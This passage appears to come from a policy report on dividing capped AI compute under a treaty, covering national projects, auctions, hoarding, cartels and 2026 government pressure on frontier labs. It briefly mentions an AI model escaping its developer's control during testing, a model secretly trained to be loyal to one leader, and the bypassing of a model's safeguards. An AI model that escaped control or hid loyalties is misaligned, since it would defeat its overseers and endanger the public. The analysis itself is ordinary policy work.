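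A single project may also be slow to correct its mistakes. Belfield expects a partnership to be more bureaucratic than the market and notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. If managers dropped the best approach, as South Korea's contest may have done when it eliminated Motif, no outside lab would have the compute to prove them wrong.

### Racing and theft

Labs that compete for customers have a reason to release models before testing them properly. Merging the labs would remove that domestic pressure, but Forethought points out that teams within one project can race too. Competition can also improve safety, because labs look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. Under a treaty, no lab could race ahead by buying more chips than its share allowed. Rules on testing before release could prevent much of the remaining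 racing.

The effect on other countries is harder to judge. Forethought expects centralising American development to make China speed up and try harder to steal models. Leaders who had justified a project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. A working treaty would reduce both problems, though a foreign government might still fear a state project more than three companies. Belfield thinks including allies would help, because a president could hardly persuade several governments to plan a surprise attack in secret.

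Security is a better argument for merging labs. A thief who wants a frontier model can choose the least protected lab, so each extra lab adds another target. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a policy research organisation. The highest levels, meant to stop foreign governments, could involve intrusive background checks, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones. Companies are unlikely to adopt such rules unless their rivals do, because the rules slow research and drive staff away.

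However, a government could impose the same rules on three labs and help them pay for guards and secure buildings. A single project would also be a more valuable target, and a very large one could have as many people and buildings to protect as the labs it replaced. The Manhattan Project was extremely secretive, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Merging the labs would improve security most if the government could properly protect only one site.

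### Inspection

Foreign inspectors would have fewer places to visit if all frontier training took place at one site. Belfield suggests that a joint project could be the main site for treaty monitoring, and that training runs would be harder to hide because the partners would need to share information.

A purely national project would leave fewer sites to inspect, but the government would be policing itself. When private labs hold the compute, the government has a reason to catch a lab that exceeds its share, and rival labs have a reason to report it. If the government ran the project and also classified it, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on their own access. A shared facility would keep most of the convenience of a single site, and employees from several labs would still see how the chips were being used.

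### Concentration of power

Forethought worries most that a single project would have no comparable rival. No competitor would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to one leader. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Because it would work closely with the government, a small group could control both. In the extreme case, Forethought fears a coup that leads to a permanent dictatorship.

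Control of frontier AI would still be concentrated if labs stayed private. Belfield notes that only four or five very large companies and their partners could work at the frontier in 2024, so a merger might reduce perhaps four projects to one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. In both cases, one person can make a decision that may harm millions. This is an argument for shared control of any frontier developer, public or private.

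A project could have safeguards built into its structure. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbidding the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Its stricter design for an international project would require a two-thirds vote to release a model, give each founding country only part of the encrypted model, and let leaders from every founding country shut down the data centres.

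These protections would be weaker in a project with only one country, because foreign partners are harder to dismiss than domestic institutions. The example country could divide the keys among the legislature, a court and an independent regulator, but a government that controlled all three could obtain all the keys. Competition between labs has a similar advantage, since a lab loses business if it stops watching its rivals, while officials can stop enforcing a rule.

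### Two precedents for speed and redundancy

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. Berg and Ho put its peak cost at 0.4 percent of the American economy, which would be about $122 billion a year now. Belfield writes that the project's head, Leslie Groves, had the highest priority for scarce materials and drew on a secret account that even the vice president did not know about.

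The Manhattan Project was fast partly because it pursued several methods at once. It built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 its scientists found that their planned plutonium bomb would not work, and they quickly reorganised their laboratory around a different design. A single project can therefore support rival approaches and correct a serious mistake. But the Manhattan Project had almost unlimited money. Under a compute cap, each extra approach would take chips from the others.

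The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in more basic ways. The Manhattan Project was meant to go as fast as possible, while a treaty project would be meant to go slowly. The wartime project made a weapon for one customer, but AI companies already serve the public and would have to keep doing so. The bomb's designers also had a clear test of success, whereas an AI model can pass many tests and still behave badly later.

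Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* likewise considers nuclear weapons a poor guide to how people will use AGI. It also doubts that developers will need data centres costing $100 billion or more. That doubt is harder to defend now, since companies have kept building larger sites, such as Colossus 2.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, relied on separate teams. In 2020 it backed six main candidates, two for each of three technologies, and supported large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. By the end of the year, regulators had authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which used the same technology. Sanofi and GSK delayed theirs after a weak immune response in older people, and American regulators never authorised AstraZeneca's. If the government had picked one of the six at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance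 of an authorised vaccine that year.

The result supports spreading compute across different technical approaches, which matters more than the number of companies. It is much weaker evidence about dangerous models. A vaccine that failed in trials did little harm beyond them, and regulators could test each candidate before the public used it, but an AI model might escape its developer's control during testing. Vaccine companies could also build more factories, while labs under a cap would divide a fixed supply of compute.

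### Ending a national project

A treaty may expire or collapse, so the law that creates a project should also provide for its end. The Manhattan Project closed after a civilian agency took over its work at the start of 1947, but state control lasted much longer, and American companies could not own nuclear fuel until 1964. Oak Ridge and Argonne, the laboratories whose supercomputers INCITE shares out, grew out of the wartime project.

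In March 1920, the United States returned the railways it had taken over during the First World War. A 1918 law had based the owners' compensation on their earlier earnings and set a deadline for returning the lines after the peace. The companies could resume business because they still owned recognisable tracks and trains.

Labs would be harder to restore. After several years, a merged project would have one research staff, one set of models and few of the original chips. The government could give every former lab a copy of the models, which would be easier than dividing a railway, but each copy would be another target for thieves. Lab C might have no customers or research team left.

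Forethought's draft treaty sets interim terms and requires a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the members could not agree, they might extend the interim terms. A domestic law could avoid this by setting a default. For example, the labs' 720,000 units could return to them in the proportions they contributed, with equal rights to the models and freedom for staff to choose an employer.

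Even a clear default might fail if the treaty collapsed because another country had cheated. The government would then have 720,000 units under one management and a strong reason to use them for a very large training run, so it would be unlikely to break up the project. A shared facility would be easier to close, because the labs would still have their own researchers, models and customers, and would only need to take back their chips or regain permission to run them elsewhere.

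## Effects on competition among frontier labs

Keeping several labs does not guarantee that they compete. Today a small lab can catch up by buying more chips. Under a cap, it can get more compute only if another user gets less or the national allowance rises. A lab may therefore want compute for its own work, or just to keep a rival from having it.

### How concentrated compute is now

A few American companies already use most of the compute at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

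| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval | Percent of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10 |

Competition agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. These five labs score about 2,200. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated, but compute is only one input to an AI product. In the example country, the three labs score about 4,300 under plain grandfathering. After the auction, the score falls to about 3,400 because Newcomer D gets an eighth of the compute.

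Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily that year, it passed SpaceXAI's year-end level around April, which put SpaceXAI about eight months behind. A lab can close a gap that size while it can still buy chips. If a treaty had frozen every lab's compute that December, SpaceXAI would have stayed at a third of OpenAI's level. Smaller developers would have stayed much further behind, including the South Korean start-up Motif, which had about a thousandth of OpenAI's compute.

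### Buying compute to keep a rival out

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that a company may gain by patenting an invention it never uses. Norbäck et al. (2020) explain that such "sleeping patents" keep new competitors out of the company's market. By the same reasoning, a lab may gain by holding compute it never uses, because this keeps the compute from competitors.

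Suppose one block of compute would let Lab D enter a market that Lab A has to itself. A earns $100 million a year if D stays out. If D enters, A earns $60 million and D earns $25 million. D will therefore pay up to $25 million for a year's use of the block, while A will pay up to $40 million to keep D out. A wins the block for just over $25 million and is almost $15 million better off than if D had entered, even if it leaves the block idle.

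Firm A can outbid Firm D because one company alone would earn $100 million, while two competitors would earn $85 million combined. A single company usually earns more than two competitors combined because competition lowers prices. Customers would benefit from those lower prices, but they don't bid in the auction.

Without a cap, D could order chips elsewhere and A's purchase would achieve little. Even with a cap, A's plan could fail if the government sold two blocks and either would let D in. A would then have to buy both for about $50 million, more than D's entry would cost it. D also benefits from having more labs already in the market. Suppose D's entry would cost Lab A $20 million, Lab B $12 million and Lab C $8 million. None would pay $25 million alone, and each would rather let the others pay.

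An established lab that buys compute to keep it from rivals could easily get around a rule against leaving blocks idle. Selling many small blocks at regular intervals would make it more expensive to shut rivals out. A reserve for newcomers that the established lab cannot bid for would be more reliable.

SpaceX's behaviour suggests that companies do not always hoard compute. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting AI computing power to these two companies. Both compete with SpaceX's own Grok models. Elon Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. But Anthropic and Google have other suppliers, so SpaceX could not have kept them out of the market by refusing to rent to them. Under a cap, a refusal could harm them much more, and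 SpaceX would have more reason to refuse.

Gilbert and Newbery's result also depends on the winner being unable to resell. If D won the block, A could offer D $30 million a year for it. D would make $5 million more than by competing, and A would still save $10 million. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, concludes that pre-emptive patenting never occurs when companies can transfer patents, but that one company still ends up with the whole market. D would therefore profit from resale, but customers would not gain a second supplier. Some small holders of HFC allowances already transfer all they receive, so a regulator should review sales from newcomers to large labs much as it would review a merger.

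### When labs fear a rival's lead

Lab A might care a great deal about which rival wins a block. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses sales in which buyers care who else might win. Its main example is the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries might buy them. Both rewarded Ukraine for giving them up. The United States provided aid, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

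In their model, each buyer gains something by winning and loses a different amount depending on which rival wins instead. Suppose the example country sells one very large block that could put the winner well ahead. The figures are in billions of dollars:

| Winner | Gain to winner | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Net effect on the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10 | – | 8 | 4 | −2 |
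| Lab B | 9 | 9 | – | 3 | −3 |
| Lab C | 4 | 3 | 2 | – | −1 |

In an ordinary auction with rising bids, A would bid up to $19 billion, because the block is worth $10 billion to it and it would lose $9 billion if B won. B would stop at $17 billion, so A would win at about that price, $7 billion more than the block is worth to it. A would have been better off if the government had sold nothing, but its $7 billion loss is smaller than the $9 billion it would have lost if B had won.

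Jehiel and colleagues then work out how a seller could raise the most money. The seller warns each buyer that, if it refuses to take part, the rival it fears most will get the block. The buyers will pay to avoid that, so the most the seller can raise is:

revenue = sum of each buyer's worst loss + the greater of zero and (winner's gain − losses to others)

The second part is the firm's loss if the rival whose win would hurt it most gets the block. In the example, this loss is $9 billion for A, $8 billion for B and $4 billion for C. Whichever firm won, the others would lose more than it gained, so the government would do best to keep the block and collect the total of these losses, $21 billion. If C valued the block at $6 billion instead of $4 billion, the government would sell it to C, although C still valued it least. C would pay $10 billion, and A and B would pay $6 billion each without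 getting any compute.

No government should threaten labs in this way, because it would amount to a protection racket. Lost profit is also a poor measure of public harm, since customers gain if C wins them from A by charging less. The model is more useful as a warning about ordinary auctions. A lab may bid high more because it fears its rivals than because it has useful work for the compute, and the money may come out of its research or safety budget. Smaller blocks and a holding cap would reduce this fear by limiting how far one purchase could put a lab ahead.

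Bids also reveal very little about danger. In a second version of the model, each buyer privately knows how much harm its win would do to the others. Because that harm does not affect what the buyer is willing to pay, the seller cannot learn it from the bids and may sell when it would be better to keep the item. A lab with a reckless plan could likewise outbid a careful one, so the government would have to check safety before letting either bid.

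### What resale can fix

If a government gives compute to the wrong users, the right ones can try to buy it from them, but a trader large enough to move the price may hinder this. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a permit market with one such company. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, explains Hahn's main result, which is that the company distorts trade unless its free permits exactly match what it would hold in a competitive market. It sells too few permits when it has an excess, to keep the price up, and buys too few when it is short, to keep the price down.

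Suppose that in the example country Lab A and all the other users combined value compute identically. Each side's first unit would bring a rent of $14,000 a year, and the value of another unit falls by $20 for every thousand units the side already has. The best division is 400,000 units each, at a rent of $6,000. If A can set the price, trade leads to these results:

| A's free share | A's trade | A's final holding | Price per unit |
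|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | Sells 133,000 | 467,000 | $7,333 |
| 400,000 | None | 400,000 | $6,000 |
| 200,000 | Buys 133,000 | 333,000 | $4,667 |

If A starts with 200,000 units too many or too few, the misallocation would waste $800 million a year without resale and $89 million with it. Resale therefore prevents most of this waste even though A manipulates the price, provided the other users are numerous and trade freely.

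Trade may work much less well among three labs that know one another. In the early 1980s, Wisconsin let paper mills and sewage plants on the Fox River trade pollution permits. The potential savings seemed large, but Montero mentions only one documented trade. Lab A also has a reason not to sell that Hahn's model leaves out. If the buyer is a competitor, each unit it buys helps it take Lab A's customers. Montero cautions that such competition does not always reduce trade, because a company that cuts its output to raise prices has permits to spare.

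Firms that hold a large share of permits do not always manipulate the market. Four companies received 43 percent of American sulphur dioxide permits for 1995 to 1999, and two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that they distorted trade. But in California's market for nitrogen oxides, another air pollutant, electricity generators appear to have used high permit prices to justify charging more for power. Neither case settles whether large holders of compute would manipulate the market, since many power companies served separate regions and would not have lost customers by selling permits to one another.

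A large lab could also skip an auction, let smaller users buy everything cheaply and then buy from them. With the numbers above, A would get 267,000 units at about $3,300 each instead of 400,000 at $6,000, and would be $533 million a year better off. The government could bar a lab that skips an auction from buying units for some months afterward.

Expiry dates help limit hoarding. Montero reports a numerical example in which a company that held the whole stock of storable permits raised the opening price by 55 percent. A lab that could not carry unused compute into later years would have less scope to raise prices this way.

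### Cloud companies as suppliers, investors and rivals

Cloud companies often supply a lab, own part of it and compete with it at the same time. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC, and gave the investors certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The FTC warned that the partnerships could affect access to computing resources.

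Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its share sale that its suppliers could put their own compute needs first, and could learn enough about Anthropic's requirements to inform their own strategies (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In a compute auction, a cloud company bidding against its own customer might know almost exactly how much compute the customer needed.

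Anthropic also has agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. But either company can give 90 days' notice to end them, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A lab that loses a supplier today can look for another, but under a cap, other suppliers might have no permitted capacity left.

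The danger is much smaller if the lab holds the compute share itself. Chip owners in the example country have more chips than the allowance lets them run, so until they dispose of the surplus, they would have to compete for tenants that hold shares. If the owners held the shares, tenants would have to compete for usable chips. A government that gave shares to owners would need to require long notice periods and equal terms for rivals.

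Investing in a lab weakens a cloud company's motive to exclude it but does not remove that motive. If A owned 15 percent of D, it would receive $3.75 million of D's $25 million profit, but it would still pay up to $36.25 million to keep D out.

The regulator would have to decide when an investment makes two companies count as one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 45 percent of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025. If Google's investment in Anthropic meant they were counted together, they might exceed a holding cap. Ignoring such investments, however, could let a large company gain influence over several labs' shares of the allowance. Rights to control a lab's decisions or compute are a better test than the size of the investment.

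Anthropic is trying to depend less on these suppliers by leasing data centres that outside partners will build and run. Forlini reports that the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, so few newcomers could copy the plan.

### Whether scarcity rewards efficient labs

A cap might help small labs by making clever algorithms more valuable than large data centres. Bornstein and Bedi point to DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. American export controls cut it off from the best chips, so it designed models that use less computation. They performed about as well as the leading models and cost a fraction as much to train and run. This suggests that the gap in ability between developers can be much smaller than the gap in compute.

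However, efficiency gains are larger for large labs. Suppose Lab A has 400,000 units and Lab D has 20,000. A method that saves 10 percent of the compute frees 40,000 units for A, worth $240 million a year at the example's rent, but only 2,000 for D, worth $12 million. A can therefore afford to spend far more looking for such methods, and it has more compute for the search. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs.

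A more efficient method narrows A's lead over D only while D keeps it secret. If D halves the compute it needs, its 20,000 units do the work of 40,000, and A's lead shrinks from twenty times to ten times. Once A copies the method, its lead returns to twenty times. Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge that large companies quickly adopt published research, that a start-up would need billions of dollars to bring a secret method to market, and that nearly 70 percent of people who completed AI doctorates in 2023 went into industry.

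D could raise money by selling its saved permits, which the scheme allows, but it would be selling compute to the labs it hopes to catch. Efficiency is more likely to help a newcomer that already has enough compute to turn a good idea into a product.

### Agreements between labs

Any government dividing compute would want to consult the labs, and the labs would want to coordinate what they told it. That coordination risks creating a cartel, whose members have to agree on how much each may produce and catch those that cheat. Labs that settled their own shares of compute would already have agreed on production limits, and the treaty's inspectors would do much of the work of catching cheats. The labs could then easily go on to agree on prices or on which customers each would serve.

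Fear of a rival can break up a cartel of buyers. In the model that Jehiel and colleagues studied, all the buyers would be better off if they boycotted the sale together. But any buyer could then break the agreement and get the block for slightly less than it was worth to them. The boycott therefore fails unless buyers can pay one another, in which case a profitable agreement usually exists.

Labs have many ways to hide such payments, because they already rent one another's chips and share investors. In the earlier example, Lab A had to pay $25 million to outbid D. It could instead sign a $10 million contract with D for services it did not need, on the understanding that D would stay out of the auction. Both would gain, and the treasury would receive almost nothing.

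Montero has designed a variant of the Vickrey auction that returns part of each payment. Even if all the bidders collude, the permits still go to those who value them most, though the bidders might pay nothing for them.

Each lab should give the regulator its compute figures and requests separately from the other labs. Officials should attend any joint meetings of the labs and publish the minutes. If the legislature exempts these meetings from competition law, the exemption should cover discussion of compute shares and safety, but not prices, customers or wages.

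### The methods compared

| Method | Who gains most | How a newcomer gets in | Main form of abuse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shares based on past use | The largest existing labs | Set-aside or purchase | Inflated records of past use | Checks against chip purchases and electricity bills |
| Queue | The first to apply | Applying early | Oversized requests | Deposits that applicants can lose |
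| Lottery | Lucky entrants, including speculators | Winning a draw | Mass applications | Small lots and a ban on resale |
| Auction | The treasury and the richest labs | Outbidding a lab | Pre-emptive buying and collusion | Small blocks, sealed bids and a holding cap |
| Licences granted by officials | Labs with political support | Persuading officials | Lobbying and favouritism | Published reasons and appeals |
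| Research and small-company reserve | Universities and start-ups | Expert review | Large labs applying through others | Checks on funders and on who controls the models |
| Defence and government reserve | Agencies and their contractors | A government contract | Exaggerated needs | Independent reviewers |
| Safety conditions | Labs that can comply most cheaply | Meeting the standard, with a temporary exemption from some rules | Compliance only on paper | Audits with a right of entry |
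| National project | The project's leaders and chosen partners | Joining it or adapting its models | Use of the project for political ends | Shared control and an end date |

Some of these remedies conflict. A complete ban on resale would stop D from selling its compute to A, but would also stop users from trading to correct a poor initial division. A government could let small holders trade freely among themselves and let large labs sell to anyone, but require approval for large labs to buy. Lab A could still sell spare compute to D, but it would have to explain to a regulator why it needed to buy D's.

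## Pressure toward state control of AI development

A regulator that must approve a lab's compute purchases already has some say in how the lab grows. A treaty would give the government more reasons to involve itself in labs' work, and a quota would give it an unusually strong way to do so.

### How a quota draws the state in

The government signs the treaty, so it is responsible for what its labs do. If Lab B secretly carried out a forbidden training run, other countries would treat it as the government's violation and might abandon their own limits. Officials would therefore want to know about a risky experiment before it started.

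Officials would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres to find out in time. Inspectors who review training plans also learn things officials could use for other purposes, such as which lab is about to release a better model.

The government would also control a permission that every lab has to renew. A lab can pay a fine and keep operating, but if it loses its share it has to switch off its chips, and under a cap it may find no other compute to rent. The scarcity rent of $2.4 billion a year on Lab A's 400,000 units understates this power, because Lab A would have no business without the units. If officials renewed the units even a month late, Lab A would lose the use of compute worth about $530 million at market prices.

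### Rules, renewals, stakes and takeovers

In the mildest form of state control, the law sets the same duties for every lab, such as a minimum for safety research, and officials can require nothing more of a lab that meets them.

Officials gain more power if they can bargain over renewals. They might approve a lab's share of compute on the understanding that the lab will sell to the army, build in a particular region or drop a lawsuit. Nobody has to write these conditions into the licence, and a nervous lab may offer to meet them before anyone asks.

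American broadcasters have faced similar pressure. In September 1972, President Nixon predicted on a White House tape that the Washington Post would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Over the next few months, challengers including Nixon allies applied to take over the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both, but spent more than a million dollars on the legal fight.

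A government that owns a stake in a lab receives part of the lab's profits and may get to vote at shareholder meetings. How much control this gives the government depends on the terms of the stake.

In a takeover, the government runs the lab's work itself. A quota would make this cheaper. A government that seizes a company normally has to pay for it, but if shares expire every year and are not property, officials could decline to renew Lab A's units and issue them to a state project without paying for them. Buying ten-year rights to the same units would cost $20 billion at the example country's auction price of $50,000 a unit, roughly the present value of ten years of scarcity rent. If its units were not renewed, Lab A would still own its chips but could no longer run them, so it might have to sell them cheaply.

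### Whether private labs could survive a treaty

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that a country cannot have both a deal with China and privately owned frontier labs. In the reader's view, a government would have reason to sign only if it believed superintelligence was coming and was extremely dangerous, and a government that believed this would not leave it to companies. The reader added that presidential candidates would compete to offer the simplest answer to public fear of AI, which would be a government takeover. The Defense Production Act and past nationalisations would supply the legal power.

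The first step is doubtful, because a government can consider a technology very dangerous and still prefer to regulate its owners. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit chemical plants that have stayed private. The comparison is imperfect because most of those plants make ordinary products that the convention allows, whereas a frontier lab's main product is what a compute treaty would limit.

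The second step leaves out other reasons to sign. A government might fear a rival's military AI, or want time to deal with job losses, without thinking its own companies are unfit to build the technology.

The US government would probably need a new law to take over AI labs, although Congress might pass one quickly after a disaster. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapsed the following year.

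The political claim is the hardest to dismiss. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes growing hostility to AI companies among President Trump's own supporters. But *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump said no when TIME asked him in September 2026 whether he would nationalise the frontier labs. No treaty was in force at the time, so his answer is only modest evidence of what a president would do under one.

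Officials would still be tempted to take over labs, especially after an accident or a violation. But if they can refuse to renew a lab's compute allowance, they may get most of what they want without paying to run the lab themselves. Labs therefore seem more likely to stay nominally private while depending on the government than to be openly nationalised.

### Government pressure on American labs in 2026

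The US government has put heavy pressure on frontier labs without imposing a quota. Its longest dispute is with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Trump ordered all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work.

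The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic lost most of the practical benefit of its first victory because the Pentagon needed only one designation to stand.

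The government also began to take part in the release of new models. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to be covered, using a classified testing process. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, still calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

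Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models that Anthropic had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it concluded that it could not otherwise comply. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the order on 30 June after a review.

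The government may have had a sound reason for its order. Anthropic itself had presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, told his followers he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about security. If officials refused to renew a lab's compute share without detailed reasons, outsiders would have the same difficulty judging their motive.

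Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?* argues that release reviews protect large labs from competition, because a 30-day wait is trivial for a company with a Washington office but serious for a small one. The June export order doesn't fit this argument well, since it affected one of the largest labs. The argument is stronger for compute renewals because the fixed cost of paperwork, like that of safety rules, would burden Newcomer D most.

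### Government stakes in technology companies

In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet disbursed, and it took no seat on the board. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The Miami Herald reports that the government has invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump returned to office. In the Intel deal, the government turned money the company was waiting for into part-ownership, and a government would have a similar opportunity when a company was waiting for its compute allowance to be renewed.

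In June, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. No frontier lab had made a deal to give the government a stake when Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in AI labs.

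Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that stakes would give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow. That incentive would conflict with any promise the government had made to slow them down. Kahn reported in June that a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a 5 percent stake would have been worth about $48 billion. If enforcing a treaty halved the company's value, the government would lose about $24 billion.

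Equal stakes in every established lab would remove the government's reason to favour one of them, but it would still gain from protecting them all against Newcomer D and from seeking a larger national allowance. A stake is also a poor way to collect scarcity rent. If the example country gave Lab A 10,000 free units, worth $60 million a year, a 5 percent stake would entitle the government to only about $3 million of that, while an auction would collect most of the $60 million.

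### The Choice Refrigerants case

A legislature could leave the division of compute to an agency, but in the United States, Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Choice Refrigerants, a small Georgia company, used this rule to challenge the HFC programme, arguing that Congress had told EPA to allocate allowances without any guidance on who should receive them. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the law gave EPA "exactly zero direction".

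The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in August 2025 in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The law's text required EPA only to run an allocation and trading programme "in accordance with this section", so the judges looked at the law's history. Pan (2025) wrote for the court that Congress had modelled the law on earlier programmes for refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. EPA had divided those allowances by market share, and the court held that this history gave the agency enough guidance. The Supreme Court has struck down only two laws for giving away too much legislative power, both in 1935.

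On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. This left the ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

A compute statute would be easier to attack, because there is no earlier American compute programme from which a court could infer what Congress wanted. Pan also described the division of capped allowances as a technical issue that needs little guidance from Congress, but repeated the Supreme Court's view that Congress must give more when an agency's action affects the whole economy. A national compute cap would probably have that effect. Congress could reduce the legal risk by naming the eligible users, the set-asides and the method for dividing the general pool.

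The court also said that if the allocation provision were invalid, the ban on producing or importing HFCs without allowances would be invalid too, because Congress would not have wanted a cap with no way to hand out allowances. A similar ruling on compute could remove the national cap and put the country in breach of its treaty. The statute should therefore include a fallback, which in the example country could let every user keep 80 percent of its installed compute until the legislature passed a new rule.

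Another company, IGas, lost a challenge to EPA's baseline in the same case. It wanted EPA to count imports from 2020, but the court accepted EPA's explanation that the pandemic had distorted that year and that a new baseline would disrupt the market. A lab that grew quickly after the years used for a compute baseline would probably lose a similar challenge if the agency gave sensible reasons for choosing those years.

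EPA used a formula, so the judges did not have to decide whether Congress may let officials choose the recipients, set limits on risk or cancel shares in an emergency. They also declined to consider what would happen if EPA stopped using market share, except to note that companies could challenge the change. Courts often give presidents more freedom in foreign affairs, and a government would surely argue that a treaty quota is a matter of foreign affairs, but no court has ruled on that argument for compute.

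### Safeguards against abuse

The best protection depends on what a method leaves for officials to decide:

| Method | What officials can still decide | Most useful safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shares based on past use | Baseline years, adjustments and penalties | A formula in the statute | Lawmakers can design it to favour one lab |
| Queue or lottery | Who is eligible | Published eligibility rules | Officials can delay an application |
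| Auction | Who may bid and whether a winner may keep its share | Limits fixed before bidding | Rich labs keep their advantage |
| Licences granted by officials | Nearly everything | Written reasons and fast appeals | Judges often defer on security |
| Government reserve | How much agencies need | An allocator outside those agencies | Secret needs are hard to check |
| Safety conditions | Whether a lab has complied | Independent assessors | Assessors can be biased or pressured |

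Published formulas take the most power away from officials, because a lab can calculate its own share and prove an error. They protect labs less if the agency can adjust the result. For example, the assistance factor in Bornstein and Bedi's formula would let a regulator cut a company's allowance because of monopolistic behaviour, which is much harder to measure than past use.

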